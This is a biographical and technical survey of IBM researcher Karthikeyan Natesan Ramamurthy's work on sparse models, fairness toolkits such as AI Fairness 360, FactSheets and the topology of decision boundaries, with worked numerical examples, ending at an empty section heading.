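# Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy: Work on Fairness, Explanation and Language Model Steering at IBM Research

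## Education, career at IBM and long-time collaborators

Karthikeyan (Karthi) Natesan Ramamurthy is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He works on machine learning, in which computer programs learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of his research concerns trustworthy AI, a loose term for problems such as whether a model treats groups of people fairly and whether people can tell why it gave a particular answer. In recent years he has also worked on steering language models, which means adjusting how a trained model behaves. He came to machine learning from signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from images, sound and sensor readings. He has published nearly all his work with co-authors, much of it with the same half-dozen people.

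In his CV, Ramamurthy dates his present title from May 2022. The newest entry in the CV is a patent application from June 2022, so it may not show his current title, but he has continued to publish with the same IBM group. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026) describes a steering toolkit that IBM distributes as open-source software. He is the second of the paper's thirteen authors.

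He earned an engineering degree and his department's gold medal at Bharathiar University in India in 2004, then spent two years at the IT company HCL Technologies in Chennai. By January 2007 he was a research assistant at Arizona State University, where Andreas Spanias, a professor of signal processing, supervised his master's thesis (2008) and his doctorate (February 2013). He spent a good deal of his time in Arizona working on educational software. With Spanias and Linda Hinnov, he adapted Java-DSP, a set of online signal processing exercises, so that students could analyse records of past and present climate. IBM hired him as a research staff member in March 2013, and he has worked at its Watson center since.

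### Classifiers, features, labels and vectors

A company that wants to know which employees are likely to resign can describe each one by a few numbers, such as years in the job, salary in thousands of dollars and months since the last promotion. Each of these is a *feature*. The numbers, written in a fixed order such as (4, 62, 18), form a *vector*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The outcome to predict, "leaves" or "stays", is the *label*. A *classifier* is a trained model that uses an input's features to assign it one of several labels.

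A simple classifier might compute a score of 0.05 times the months since promotion minus 0.1 times the years in the job, and predict "leaves" whenever the score exceeds 0.4. The employee above scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the classifier predicts "leaves". In training, an algorithm sets the numbers 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4 by adjusting them on the records of past employees, whose labels the company already knows, until the predictions match those labels as often as possible. Modern models can have billions of such numbers, set on the same principle.

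An image is also a vector, a long list of pixel brightnesses. Raw pixels make poor features because a single pixel carries almost no information about what the picture shows. For his doctorate, Ramamurthy worked on a way to find better features.

### Sparse representation

A sparse representation expresses a signal *x* as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. In symbols, *x* = *Da*, where each column of the matrix *D*, called the dictionary, is one pattern. The vector *a* holds the amount of each pattern, and most of its entries are zero.

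Take a strip of four pixels with brightness (6, 6, 2, 2), bright on the left and dark on the right, and a dictionary of six patterns. Because there are more patterns than pixels, there are many ways to build the strip. Here are two:

| Pattern | Pixel values | Sparse *a* | Another *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Edge in the middle | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine stripes | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | −1 |
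| Bright ends | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dot on the left | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Dot on the right | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns add up to exactly (6, 6, 2, 2). The sparse one is more useful because it describes a grey patch with an edge down the middle.

It also helps remove noise. Suppose a bad camera records the strip as (6.3, 5.8, 2.1, 1.8). The best fit using only two patterns is 4 times the flat pattern plus 2.05 times the edge, which gives (6.05, 6.05, 1.95, 1.95). Every pixel is now within 0.05 of its true value, whereas the recorded values were off by up to 0.3. This works because a few patterns can capture the edges and smooth areas in real images, while random noise doesn't resemble any particular pattern and would need many of them.

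The general problem is to choose *a*, with at most *k* non-zero entries, to minimise the squared error ‖*x* − *Da*‖². Trying every combination is impractical at realistic sizes, since 256 patterns and *k* = 5 give about 8.8 billion combinations for a single image patch. Some practical methods therefore add patterns one at a time, always taking the one that best matches what is still unexplained. Others drop the limit on the count and penalise the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *a*, which makes the problem tractable and still drives most entries to zero.

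The dictionary need not come from a human designer. An algorithm can learn it from example images by alternating two steps: hold *D* fixed and find a sparse *a* for each example, then hold those fixed and improve *D*. If each example could use only one pattern, in an amount of exactly one, this would reduce to ordinary clustering, with each pattern the average of the examples assigned to it. Thiagarajan, Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Image Understanding Using Sparse Representations*, a short book of 2014, explored this link to clustering and used statistical learning theory to analyse how well a learned dictionary carries over to new images. (In his CV Ramamurthy lists the book under a slightly different title and with three authors. The title page has four, the fourth being Pavan Turaga of Arizona State.)

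At the end of his doctorate, Ramamurthy contributed a method that uses several dictionaries at once. In *Ensemble Sparse Models for Image Analysis*, Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2013) approximated an image by a weighted combination of the outputs of many weak sparse models. If one model sets a pixel too high and another sets it too low, the errors partly cancel. They built the dictionaries either by picking example patches at random, which takes little computation, or by boosting, in which each round learns a new dictionary aimed at the examples that the previous round reconstructed badly. Their analysis showed that even in the worst case the ensemble can do better than any single model in it. The method beat baseline approaches at clustering on several standard datasets, but it only matched other recent methods at super-resolution, the sharpening of a small image into a larger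 one.

He and his Arizona colleagues applied sparse models beyond photographs, to identifying targets in radar images and outlining tumours in medical scans. The tumour method led to a US patent in 2017. The book also recommends sparse models as "parsimonious, interpretable, and efficient". They are interpretable because one can see which few patterns produced a result. This isn't possible with a large neural network, and much of his later work on explanation tries to recover something of the kind.

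### Staff turnover, insurance and sorghum

At IBM he first worked on business data. In 2013, with Kush Varshney and Moninder Singh, he applied quantile regression to workforce records. Instead of an average, this method can predict, for instance, the value that only one case in ten will exceed, which is often what a manager needs for planning. He and six co-authors won the best application paper award at the 2015 IEEE conference on data science and advanced analytics (DSAA) for a tool that estimates each employee's propensity to leave. A companion paper that year dealt with identifying employees for re-skilling. Models like these score individual people, and any unfairness in past pay or promotion can affect the scores through the input features. His research on fairness, from 2017 onward, addresses this kind of problem.

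Dennis Wei, Ramamurthy and Varshney presented the insurance work, which dealt with covariate shift and *k*-anonymity, at the 2015 SIAM data mining conference. An insurer entering a new market has cost records for its existing customers, but the people who will buy the new policies may be older or poorer. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes while the relation between features and costs stays the same. The usual remedy is to reweight the old records. If people over sixty make up 10 percent of the old records and 30 percent of the new market, each of their records counts three times. Privacy protection makes this harder. Under *k*-anonymity, the holder of the data coarsens it until every person shares their identifying features with at least *k* − 1 others, so a man of 43 might become one of five people "aged 40 to 49". Coarser ages give a less precise picture of the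 distribution that the weights depend on. The same three authors returned to this problem in a 2018 paper, *Distribution-Preserving k-Anonymity*.

In a speaker biography, O'Reilly (2019) credited him with a best paper award at the conference for the 2015 paper. That is almost certainly wrong, since his own CV and that of his co-author Varshney (2026) both list an honorable mention.

The largest of the early projects was in agriculture. From August 2015 to May 2019, Purdue University, IBM Research and the University of Queensland shared a $6.66 million grant from ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, to automate the measurement of sorghum, a cereal that can also serve as an energy crop. Breeders need to compare thousands of plants, and measuring them by hand is slow. Ramamurthy and his colleagues predicted plant traits from aerial images and worked on software to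 detect and count panicles, the plants' seed heads. In 2019 he, Min-hwan Oh and Peder Olsen wrote a paper on counting sorghum heads. Counting people in crowds also involves small, overlapping objects, and the same three published a paper on it, with estimates of the uncertainty, at the AAAI conference in 2020.

### Awards and patents

IBM has given Ramamurthy several internal awards, including a Corporate Technical Award for trustworthy AI in 2021 and three Outstanding Technical Achievement Awards in 2022. Varshney lists the same 2021 award, so it seems to reflect the group's standing more than Ramamurthy's individual contribution. His CV lists 22 patents and applications, four of which had US patent numbers at the time. He has received more patents since, and his page in Trea's patent database lists grants up to October 2024, including one for moving a classifier's decision boundary, the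 set of points where it switches from one label to another.

The *Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy* page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, includes a 2025 biology paper on black seed extract by another person with the same name, so counting Ramamurthy's papers requires care.

### The people he works with

Jayaraman Thiagarajan was Ramamurthy's closest collaborator in Arizona and co-authored most of his conference papers up to 2013. After Thiagarajan moved to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the two kept writing together, on image models and later on looking inside neural networks. Prasanna Sattigeri, also a student of Spanias, worked with Ramamurthy on the ensemble paper and on signals from ion-channel sensors, which detect molecules by the tiny currents through a pore. Sattigeri also moved to IBM, where both worked on a system that searched the medical literature for evidence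 that existing drugs could serve new purposes.

Varshney is probably Ramamurthy's most important collaborator at IBM. He joined the company in 2010 and had a similar background, with a master's thesis at MIT on forming radar images and a 2008 paper on sparse representation. Their joint papers began in 2013 with the workforce data and soon extended to the topology of data, or its overall shape. Both were on the large team that built AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit for detecting and reducing bias. Varshney has been an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank, since April 2024, and according to IBM Research he directs its work on Human-Centered Trustworthy AI.

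Dennis Wei, the lead author of the insurance paper, is another MIT electrical engineer. He lists optimization, signal processing and statistics among his interests, and his fairness papers with Ramamurthy treat the removal of bias as an optimization problem. Ramamurthy's work with Amit Dhurandhar is mostly on explanation, that is, accounts of why a model gave the output it did. Marquis Who's Who (2024) described Dhurandhar as a principal research scientist and IBM's strategic lead for explainable AI. That description comes from a promotional press release, so it is good evidence for his title in June 2024 but not for much else. According to dblp, he and Ramamurthy also co-wrote *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* with others that year. The paper presents a method for ranking models by quality when the correct answers are not available.

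By then language models had become a main subject for Ramamurthy as well. At NeurIPS in 2023, he and his co-authors reported that small language models generalised better to longer inputs without explicit positional encoding, the signal that marks each word's place in a text, than with the common encodings. In 2025 he returned to the theme of his doctorate in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, written with Jesus Rios, Pierre Dognin and Ronny Luss. The paper is about adapting a model by changing only a sparse random selection of its parameters. Ramamurthy's work with Erik Miehling, lead author of the AI Steerability 360 toolkit, also dates from this later period. The toolkit's other authors include Varshney, Wei and Dognin.

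## Measuring and reducing bias in data and models

Models that score people, like Ramamurthy's early ones at IBM, can carry over unfairness from past decisions. To check for this, one picks a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not lead to unfair treatment, and compares outcomes between the groups it defines.

### Two measures and what they miss

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 36 of 100 from a disadvantaged one. The *disparate impact ratio* is the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group, here 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. The *statistical parity difference* is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's, here 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24. If the bank approved both groups at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the difference 0.

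Under a rule of thumb in 1979 US hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. Reaching 0.8 by changing only the second group's labels requires 0.8 × 60 = 48 approvals in that group, 12 more than it has. A program could flip each of the group's 64 denials to an approval with probability 12/64, about 0.19, which would give 48 approvals on average but still leave a difference of −0.12 in approval rates.

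Neither measure accounts for whether the decisions were right. Suppose that 60 people in the first group and 36 in the second would repay a loan, and that the bank approves exactly those people. It has made no mistakes, but the ratio is still 0.6. Another measure, *equalized odds*, compares error rates. It is met when the bank approves the same share of each group among people who would repay, and the same share of each group among people who would not. This bank is perfectly fair by that standard, and raising the ratio to 0.8 by approving more people in the second group would mean lending to 12 people who would default.

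*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper on IBM's fairness toolkit, notes that it is generally impossible to satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. Its example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased and its maker, Northpointe, disagreed, largely because they were using different measures. All of these measures compare groups. *Individual fairness* is the separate idea that similar people should get similar treatment, whatever group they belong to.

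### Optimized pre-processing

Deleting a protected attribute such as race before training often fails to remove bias because other features carry the same information. US lenders once refused mortgages in postal codes where most residents were minorities, and a model trained without data on race can learn the same pattern from addresses.

Calmon, Wei and colleagues, in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, a paper for the NIPS conference of 2017, proposed changing the training data instead. Ramamurthy was the fourth of five authors, and the paper does not say who contributed what. Each record has a protected attribute *D*, other features *X* and an outcome *Y*, such as approval or denial. A program replaces *X* and *Y* with new values *X̂* and *Ŷ*, drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the original record. It leaves *D* alone. Flipping denials with probability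 12/64 is a very simple mapping of this kind. The method searches over all such mappings for the one that solves this problem:

minimise Δ( *p*(*X̂*, *Ŷ*), *p*(*X*, *Y*) )

subject to | *p*(*Ŷ* = *y* | *D* = *d*₁) / *p*(*Ŷ* = *y* | *D* = *d*₂) − 1 | ≤ ε for every pair of groups and both outcomes,

and E[ δ( (*x*, *y*), (*X̂*, *Ŷ*) ) | *D* = *d*, *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y* ] ≤ *c* for every kind of record.

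The first line keeps the new data useful. Δ measures how far the new distribution of features and outcomes is from the old one, so if Δ is small, a model trained on the new data should resemble one trained on the old.

The second line limits discrimination. It is stricter than the 80% rule because it covers unfavourable outcomes as well. With 48 approvals against 60, the second group still has 52 denials against 40, which is 30 percent more, so the bank's repaired data would pass only if ε were at least 0.3. (The paper also gives a version that compares each group with a fixed target rate.)

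The third line protects individuals. The user assigns a penalty δ to every possible change, and the expected penalty for each kind of record must stay below a cap *c*. Without this line, a trivial solution would be to replace each person's data with a random draw from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and no group would do better than another, but the new records would have nothing to do with the people they stand for.

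The two limits can conflict. Suppose a flipped label counts as 1 and the cap is 0.1. The program may flip at most a tenth of the second group's denials, which brings its approvals to 42.4 on average. Even if it also cancels a tenth of the first group's approvals, leaving 54, the ratio is only 0.785. No mapping reaches 0.8, so the user must relax one of the limits.

When a solution exists, it is fairly easy to find. The unknowns are the probabilities in the mapping. The new distribution is a weighted sum of them, the expected cost is linear in them, and the discrimination limit can be written as linear constraints, since | *p*/*q* − 1 | ≤ ε means the same as (1 − ε)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 + ε)*q*. The problem is therefore convex as long as Δ is convex in its first argument, as the common measures of distance between distributions are. Any local optimum of a convex problem is also global, so a standard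 solver can find the best mapping. The problem is no longer convex if the final model cannot legally use *D* and one adds a constraint to preserve the fairness guarantee without it.

A new applicant has no outcome yet, so the program averages over the possible outcomes and randomises only the applicant's features before passing them to the trained model.

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on 7,214 COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute, and on 32,561 records from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict high or low income and the protected attribute was sex. They trained two standard classifiers on the transformed data, with ε set to 0.05 and 0.1. Dropping race from the COMPAS data hardly affected accuracy but left much of the discrimination. The new method brought discrimination close to the chosen ε and lowered AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random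 positive case above a random negative one, by a few hundredths. An older method, learning fair representations, was run with its recommended settings. It lost less accuracy on COMPAS but removed little discrimination on Adult. Moderate changes to those settings made little difference, and the older method could reach low discrimination on Adult only with a large loss of accuracy. Since both methods can be tuned to trade accuracy for lower discrimination, the researchers did not claim that theirs was better.

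An earlier preprint, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, shows more plainly what the mapping does to people's records. Here the protected attributes were race and sex together, with ε = 0.1:

| Group | Reoffended, original data | Reoffended, transformed data |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
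| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The largest remaining gap is between 40.4 and 36.7, a ratio of 1.10, which is right at the limit. The settings all but ruled out labelling non-reoffenders as reoffenders, so the program could even out the rates only by lowering them, mostly by relabelling men who had reoffended. If the rates originally differed because police arrested black men more readily for the same conduct, the new data may be closer to the truth. Otherwise, a model trained on it will underestimate some risks. The preprint contains "no comment on the associated societal considerations".

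Some of the referees were unconvinced by the submitted version. In the reviews that NIPS published (2017), one wrote that the older method looked better on COMPAS and that the loss of accuracy made the new method's practicality questionable. Another pointed out that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of record, and twenty make over a million, before counting groups and outcomes. This seems to me the most serious limitation in practice, and it explains why the experiments used only two or three coarse features. A third complaint was that a cap on the average penalty still allows extreme changes to a few people's records. High penalties can largely prevent this. In the COMPAS experiment, a jump of more than one age category carried a penalty of at least 10,000, while the cap on the average was 0.4 or less, so the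 probability of such a jump could be no more than 1 in 25,000.

### AI Fairness 360

IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free Python package, in 2018. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes it as a summer project and names Ramamurthy among its 19 team members. The paper on the package lists its 18 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much he contributed. The package's nine algorithms included optimized pre-processing, and one of its first tutorials covered predicting medical spending. The team had worked on that subject with health insurers for years and said it had not explicitly considered fairness in that work.

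The package offered 71 metrics, among them the two from the bank example and several based on error rates. Its algorithms intervene at three points:

- Before training, four algorithms alter the data. The simplest, reweighing, gives each combination of group and label its own weight. The bank approved 96 of 200 applicants, so with no link between group and outcome each group would have 48 approvals. Approved members of the first group therefore get a weight of 48/60 = 0.8 and those of the second 48/36 = 1.33, with similar weights for the denials. Nobody's record changes.
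- During training, two algorithms alter the learning procedure. One trains the classifier against an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions. The classifier learns to be accurate while giving the adversary little to go on.
- After training, three algorithms alter the predictions. Reject option classification, for instance, takes the cases close to the decision boundary, where the classifier is least sure, and decides them in favour of the disadvantaged group.

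The choice often depends on what one has access to. A company that buys a finished model can only adjust its predictions.

Bellamy and colleagues benchmarked the algorithms on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, repeating each test on 25 random splits of the data. Reweighing and optimized pre-processing made outcomes much fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also helped, but it reduced accuracy much more, and they called it "brittle". Two methods that aim at equalized odds made little difference. Fairness scores varied much more between splits than accuracy did, especially on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. Reweighing did about as well as the far more elaborate optimized pre-processing, which slightly weakens the case for the latter, although the benchmark did not measure how well methods limit changes to individual records.

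Ramamurthy did much of the public teaching. His CV lists an invited talk on bias at NIST, the US standards agency, in March 2018, before the toolkit's release. It also lists tutorials on the toolkit at the FAT* fairness conference in January 2019 and an O'Reilly conference that April. Between those conferences, he presented the benchmark at a workshop in San Diego. He recorded a demonstration for the TWIML podcast in May 2020 and gave general talks on bias until at least May 2022. In 2020 he received an open-source award as a significant contributor. IBM also used the "360" name for other toolkits, including Uncertainty Quantification 360, on which he co-taught a tutorial in January 2022, and the later AI Steerability 360.

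In September 2020 the Linux Foundation's AI branch accepted the toolkit as an incubation project, together with two other IBM toolkits, one for explanations and one for defence against adversarial attacks (LF AI, 2020). Development has slowed since then. RepositoryStats counted 96 commits to the main branch between January 2022 and February 2025, and the latest release at that point was version 0.6.1, from April 2024. The project had 149 open issues and 56 proposed changes waiting. As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded about 2,600 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and no code added since December 2024. The project was not formally archived, but a company adopting it would have been wise to plan to do some maintenance itself.

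### From tables to language models

The toolkit's first release worked on tables of features. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied the same questions in text in *Your fairness may vary*, which appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in 2022. Ramamurthy was the third of five authors. They fine-tuned 14 language models, training them further to recognise toxic comments. The models ranged from 12 million to 400 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. The two datasets were Jigsaw, with about two million comments on news articles, and HateXplain, with about 19,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab.

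The study grouped comments rather than people because the data did not show who wrote each comment. It compared comments that mention religion with those that do not, and did the same for race and gender. It measured bias by the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of toxic comments caught and the other in the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged. The second gap matters because it can silence people who are merely talking about their own religion.

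Models of similar accuracy differed widely in fairness, and so did versions of the same model trained with only the random seed changed. The seed sets the starting values of the model's last layers and the order of the training examples. Across seeds, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy on HateXplain (the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its fairness gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who trained the model once and checked only accuracy could not tell where in that range its gap fell.

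Larger models were slightly fairer. The correlation between a model's size and its fairness gap was −0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain, so size accounted for only about 13 and 4 percent of the variation, respectively. This counts against the claim that bigger models are more biased, at least in this range, but it is weak evidence about what causes the differences, since the models also differed in architecture and training data. On Jigsaw, more training data kept narrowing the gap after accuracy had levelled off. The much smaller HateXplain dataset did not show this pattern.

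The study also tested methods that leave the model unchanged. One was optimized score transformation, published by Wei, Ramamurthy and Flavio Calmon in 2020, which adjusts a classifier's predicted probabilities as little as possible to meet a fairness limit. Applied to the model BERT on Jigsaw, it cut the gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08 and the gap for gender from 0.10 to 0.05. It barely changed the gap for race, which went from 0.10 to 0.09. The adjustment took a minute or two, whereas retraining the larger models could take a day.

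When Baldini and colleagues read through samples of the data, they disagreed with some of the toxicity labels. Ramamurthy and several of the same co-authors followed this up in a 2021 workshop paper on the difficulties of annotating toxic text, *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*

### Criticism of fairness toolkits

AI Fairness 360 has 71 metrics, and the hardest decision, which of them to use, is left to the user. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that the toolkit is often praised for its breadth and depth, but breadth can be a burden. Before the launch, IBM's designers tested a mock-up of the web demonstration that had people choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a metric. Even testers who knew AI found it overwhelming, so the designers cut this to a choice among three datasets. That fixed the demonstration, but an analyst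 at a bank still has to make all the other choices for the bank's own data. Fairlearn, a rival toolkit that Microsoft started, focuses on kinds of harm: a system may withhold opportunities or resources from some people, or it may work less well for them. I think it is better to start with the harm, because identifying it rules out most of the metrics.

Good results on the standard datasets are also weak evidence of how a method would work in a real lending or hiring system. The "reoffended" label in COMPAS comes from criminal justice records, which depend on policing as well as on what people did. If the label is biased, a classifier with equal error rates only reproduces the records equally well for each group. Adult contains people's incomes rather than decisions made about them, though the 2017 preprint suggested it as a simplified stand-in for credit approvals. Each German Credit test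 in the benchmark used data from about 300 people.

Bellamy and colleagues wrote that no single metric is best for all contexts and that choosing one takes knowledge of the subject. They also said that their metrics concern only who receives which benefits, and leave out other parts of justice such as compensation for past harm. Baldini and colleagues added that reducing bias against one group may affect other groups in ways they had not examined. These cautions answer the charge that the researchers treated fairness as just a number. They do less to address the worry that a user will report only the metric that looks best.

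### FactSheets

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, suggested that suppliers of AI services publish a standard document about each service. The proposal was based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which manufacturers in industries such as telecommunications state that a product meets a standard and report their own tests. Ramamurthy was one of seven authors on the first version and one of thirteen on the final paper.

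A FactSheet would cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data and models). The supplier would state what the output is for, which datasets it tested the service on and the results. It would also say whether it had checked each dataset for bias, whether it knew of ethical problems, and how the service handles unfamiliar data or deliberate attacks. Suppliers could keep the details of an algorithm secret but should at least name its general type. They could add test results later but never remove any, and a changed service would need a new version of the sheet.

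Arnold and colleagues wanted services to be documented mainly because buyers know much less about them than sellers do. The people who build a service are mostly data scientists, while the buyers are often software developers who can't judge it for themselves. If buyers can't tell good services from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, and careful suppliers lose out. The documentation covers whole services because a service may combine many models, and a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe.

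Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, so that suppliers and customers could work out the contents, and expected competition to make them normal, much as happened with energy labels on appliances. They saw that suppliers, who would do the testing themselves, might choose flattering conditions, so they proposed standardising the metrics and tests precisely enough for customers to repeat them. But no such standards existed in 2018, and a voluntary scheme gives suppliers little reason to agree on demanding ones. They also mentioned the opposing view that self-regulation should not stand in the way of legislation. They expected certification by outside laboratories, if it came at all, mainly for the highest-stakes, regulated and public-sector uses, and compared these with children's toys, for which US law already requires independent testing.

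## Examining trained models through topology and explanations

A FactSheet contains only what a supplier reports about a service. Ramamurthy has also examined trained models directly. With Varshney and others, he measured the shape of the boundary between a classifier's labels. In later papers, mostly with Dhurandhar, he looked for ways to explain a model's answers to the people who rely on them.

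### Pieces, loops and persistent homology

Suppose one class fills a disc and the other surrounds it. The correct decision boundary, where the label switches, is a circle. A classifier that scores points by a weighted sum of two features, like the resignation model described earlier, always has a straight line as its boundary. A straight line cannot enclose the disc, so this classifier will mislabel many points however much data it has.

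*Betti numbers* quantify this difference. The first, β₀, counts a shape's connected pieces, and β₁ counts its loops. Further Betti numbers count cavities and higher-dimensional holes. A circle and a line both have β₀ = 1, but β₁ is 1 for the circle and 0 for the line. Bending or stretching a shape does not change its Betti numbers.

Separate data points have no loops until they are joined. *Persistent homology* joins them at every scale and records which features last. For example, suppose twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, every pair no more than ε apart is linked, and each triangle whose three sides are present is filled in. While ε is below 0.52, there are twelve pieces. At 0.52, neighbouring points link into a ring, forming one piece with one loop. The loop lasts until ε reaches 1.73, when triangles cover the middle. Loops caused by noise tend to close soon after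 they form, so a long-lived loop probably belongs to the underlying shape.

### The shape of a decision boundary

Training data lie on either side of a decision boundary and rarely on it, so the usual method has to be adapted. In *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, a 2018 preprint that became an ICML paper in 2019, Natesan Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody used the class labels to find the points near the boundary. Their program first links points of opposite classes that are close together. It then links any two points of the same class that share a neighbour in the other class, and fills in the triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The resulting structure, called a complex, follows the boundary because points deep inside a class have no neighbours of the other class and drop out.

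A single distance limit works badly when some regions hold more data than others, so the improved version scales the limit to each point's distance from its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the other class. In a test with 25 circular boundaries of five sizes, the loops appeared in five batches with the fixed limit, one for each size. With local scaling, all 25 appeared at about the same scale and lasted about equally long, which makes them much easier to tell from noise.

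The paper also proves a recovery theorem for a related construction, the labelled Čech complex. This keeps the points of one class that lie near the other class, draws a ball of radius ε around each, and joins points whose balls overlap. For a suitable ε, the complex has the same Betti numbers as the true boundary with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of samples exceeds

(1/*qk*) (log 2*N* + log 1/δ)

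for each class. Here *q* is the share of the data in that class, *N* is the number of small balls it takes to cover the boundary, and *k* is the smallest share of the class that falls in any of those balls. With two equally common classes, 40 balls, *k* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,480 samples are enough.

The theorem assumes that the boundary is smooth and does not pass too close to itself. A length τ measures how close it comes; for a circle, τ is the radius. The two classes may overlap only within (3 − √8)τ of the boundary, about 0.17τ, and both must have data near every part of the boundary. A few mislabelled points far from the boundary would break the overlap condition. In practice the dimension matters more, because for images of 28 by 28 pixels the boundary has 783 dimensions and *N* can be astronomically large. The labelled Čech complex also takes too much computation, so the experiments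 used the complex that takes less, which the theorem does not cover.

### Choosing among trained models

The application was a marketplace of ready-made models, where customers often cannot run their own validation data through a vendor's models or adjust them. A customer would instead compare the topological complexity of their labelled data with that of each model. To measure a model's complexity, the researchers labelled test inputs with the model's predictions, built the complex and summed β₀ and β₁ over all scales.

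They used three sets of images with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR10). They trained a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes in each set. Telling 0 from 4 had a complexity of 479. The model trained on 0 and 9, with a complexity of 525, classified 96.08% of the images of 0 and 4 correctly, while the model trained on 0 and 5, with a complexity of 1,058, classified 63.41% correctly.

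That example is a favorable one, because a 0-versus-9 model has already been trained on one of the two digits, and a 9 looks like a 4. The preprint's appendix lists a complexity of 509 for the 6-versus-9 model, which is even closer to 479, but that model was trained on neither digit. Betti numbers do not record where a boundary lies, so two boundaries with identical counts can separate completely different classes.

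The wider test is better evidence. For each of the 45 tasks, the researchers compared the five models closest to the data in complexity with the five farthest from it. On average, the closest were more accurate in all three sets of images. But the description does not rule out including the model trained on the same task, whose near-perfect score would raise the average of the closest five by several points. The benefit came from avoiding models more complex than the data. Among simpler models, closeness made no significant difference on MNIST, and on the other two sets the much simpler models did slightly better. This conflicts with the preprint's conclusion that the method finds the complexity below which a model will generalise poorly.

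Another obstacle is that the customer needs labelled data to measure its complexity. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that reduces the number of labels required. Ramamurthy was the third of four authors, and the other three were at Arizona State. The algorithm starts with unlabelled points, links near neighbours into a graph and obtains labels at random until it has found both classes. It then takes the shortest path between two oppositely labelled points and obtains the middle point's label. Whichever label that is, one half of the path still has oppositely labelled ends, so repeated halving leads to the boundary. With 2,000 points, each search takes at most 12 labels. On synthetic data of that size, the method recovered the full topological summary of the boundary's loops from half the labels.

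Its results on model selection were mixed. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes with 15% of the points labelled, the neural network selected using topology had a 43% error rate when those points were picked at random. Active labelling cut the error to 11% when the graph linked each point to seven neighbours, but the error stayed at 43% with three neighbours. On MNIST, active labelling with the seven-neighbour graph led to a neural network with a 3.9% error rate, compared with 2.0% for random labelling.

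Li and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the topologically chosen model with those of the model that made the fewest errors on the same labelled points. On the banknotes, with random labels, the neural network error fell from 43% to 0.7%. Most of that improvement probably came from ordinary validation. A customer who can run labelled data through the candidate models should do that first, and use topology when the data are private or the models are secret. The researchers also noted that an attacker could learn a model's boundary from fewer queries and use it to design inputs that fool the model.

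### Topological deep learning

Researchers can also use topology to design models. Graph neural networks learn from things linked in pairs, such as friends in a social network. *Architectures of Topological Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that a social interaction can involve more than two people, and a force can involve more than two atoms. In a graph, three people who all know each other form a triangle, whether or not they ever meet as a group. A topological neural network can represent the group as a separate object and pass information between it and its members.

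In 2024 Ramamurthy was the fourteenth of 22 authors on an ICML position paper whose title calls topological deep learning "the new frontier for relational learning". The paper presents the approach as a complement to graph methods and acknowledges open problems, from its practical benefits to its theoretical foundations. Others in the field had already described practical obstacles. *ICML 2023 Topological Deep Learning Challenge* (2023), a report on a programming contest, said that scattered code and a lack of benchmarking had limited adoption. The survey, two of whose authors later signed the position paper, criticized the fragmented mathematical notation.

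Some of this has improved. *TopoBench* (2024) provides a common framework for benchmarking, with tools that convert ordinary graphs into richer structures. Researchers are still proposing new architectures, among them *Cup and Cap Topological Neural Network* (2026), which cites the position paper. This shows that the field is active, but it is poor evidence that the field's models have displaced graph networks in ordinary use.

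### Explanations for groups of cases

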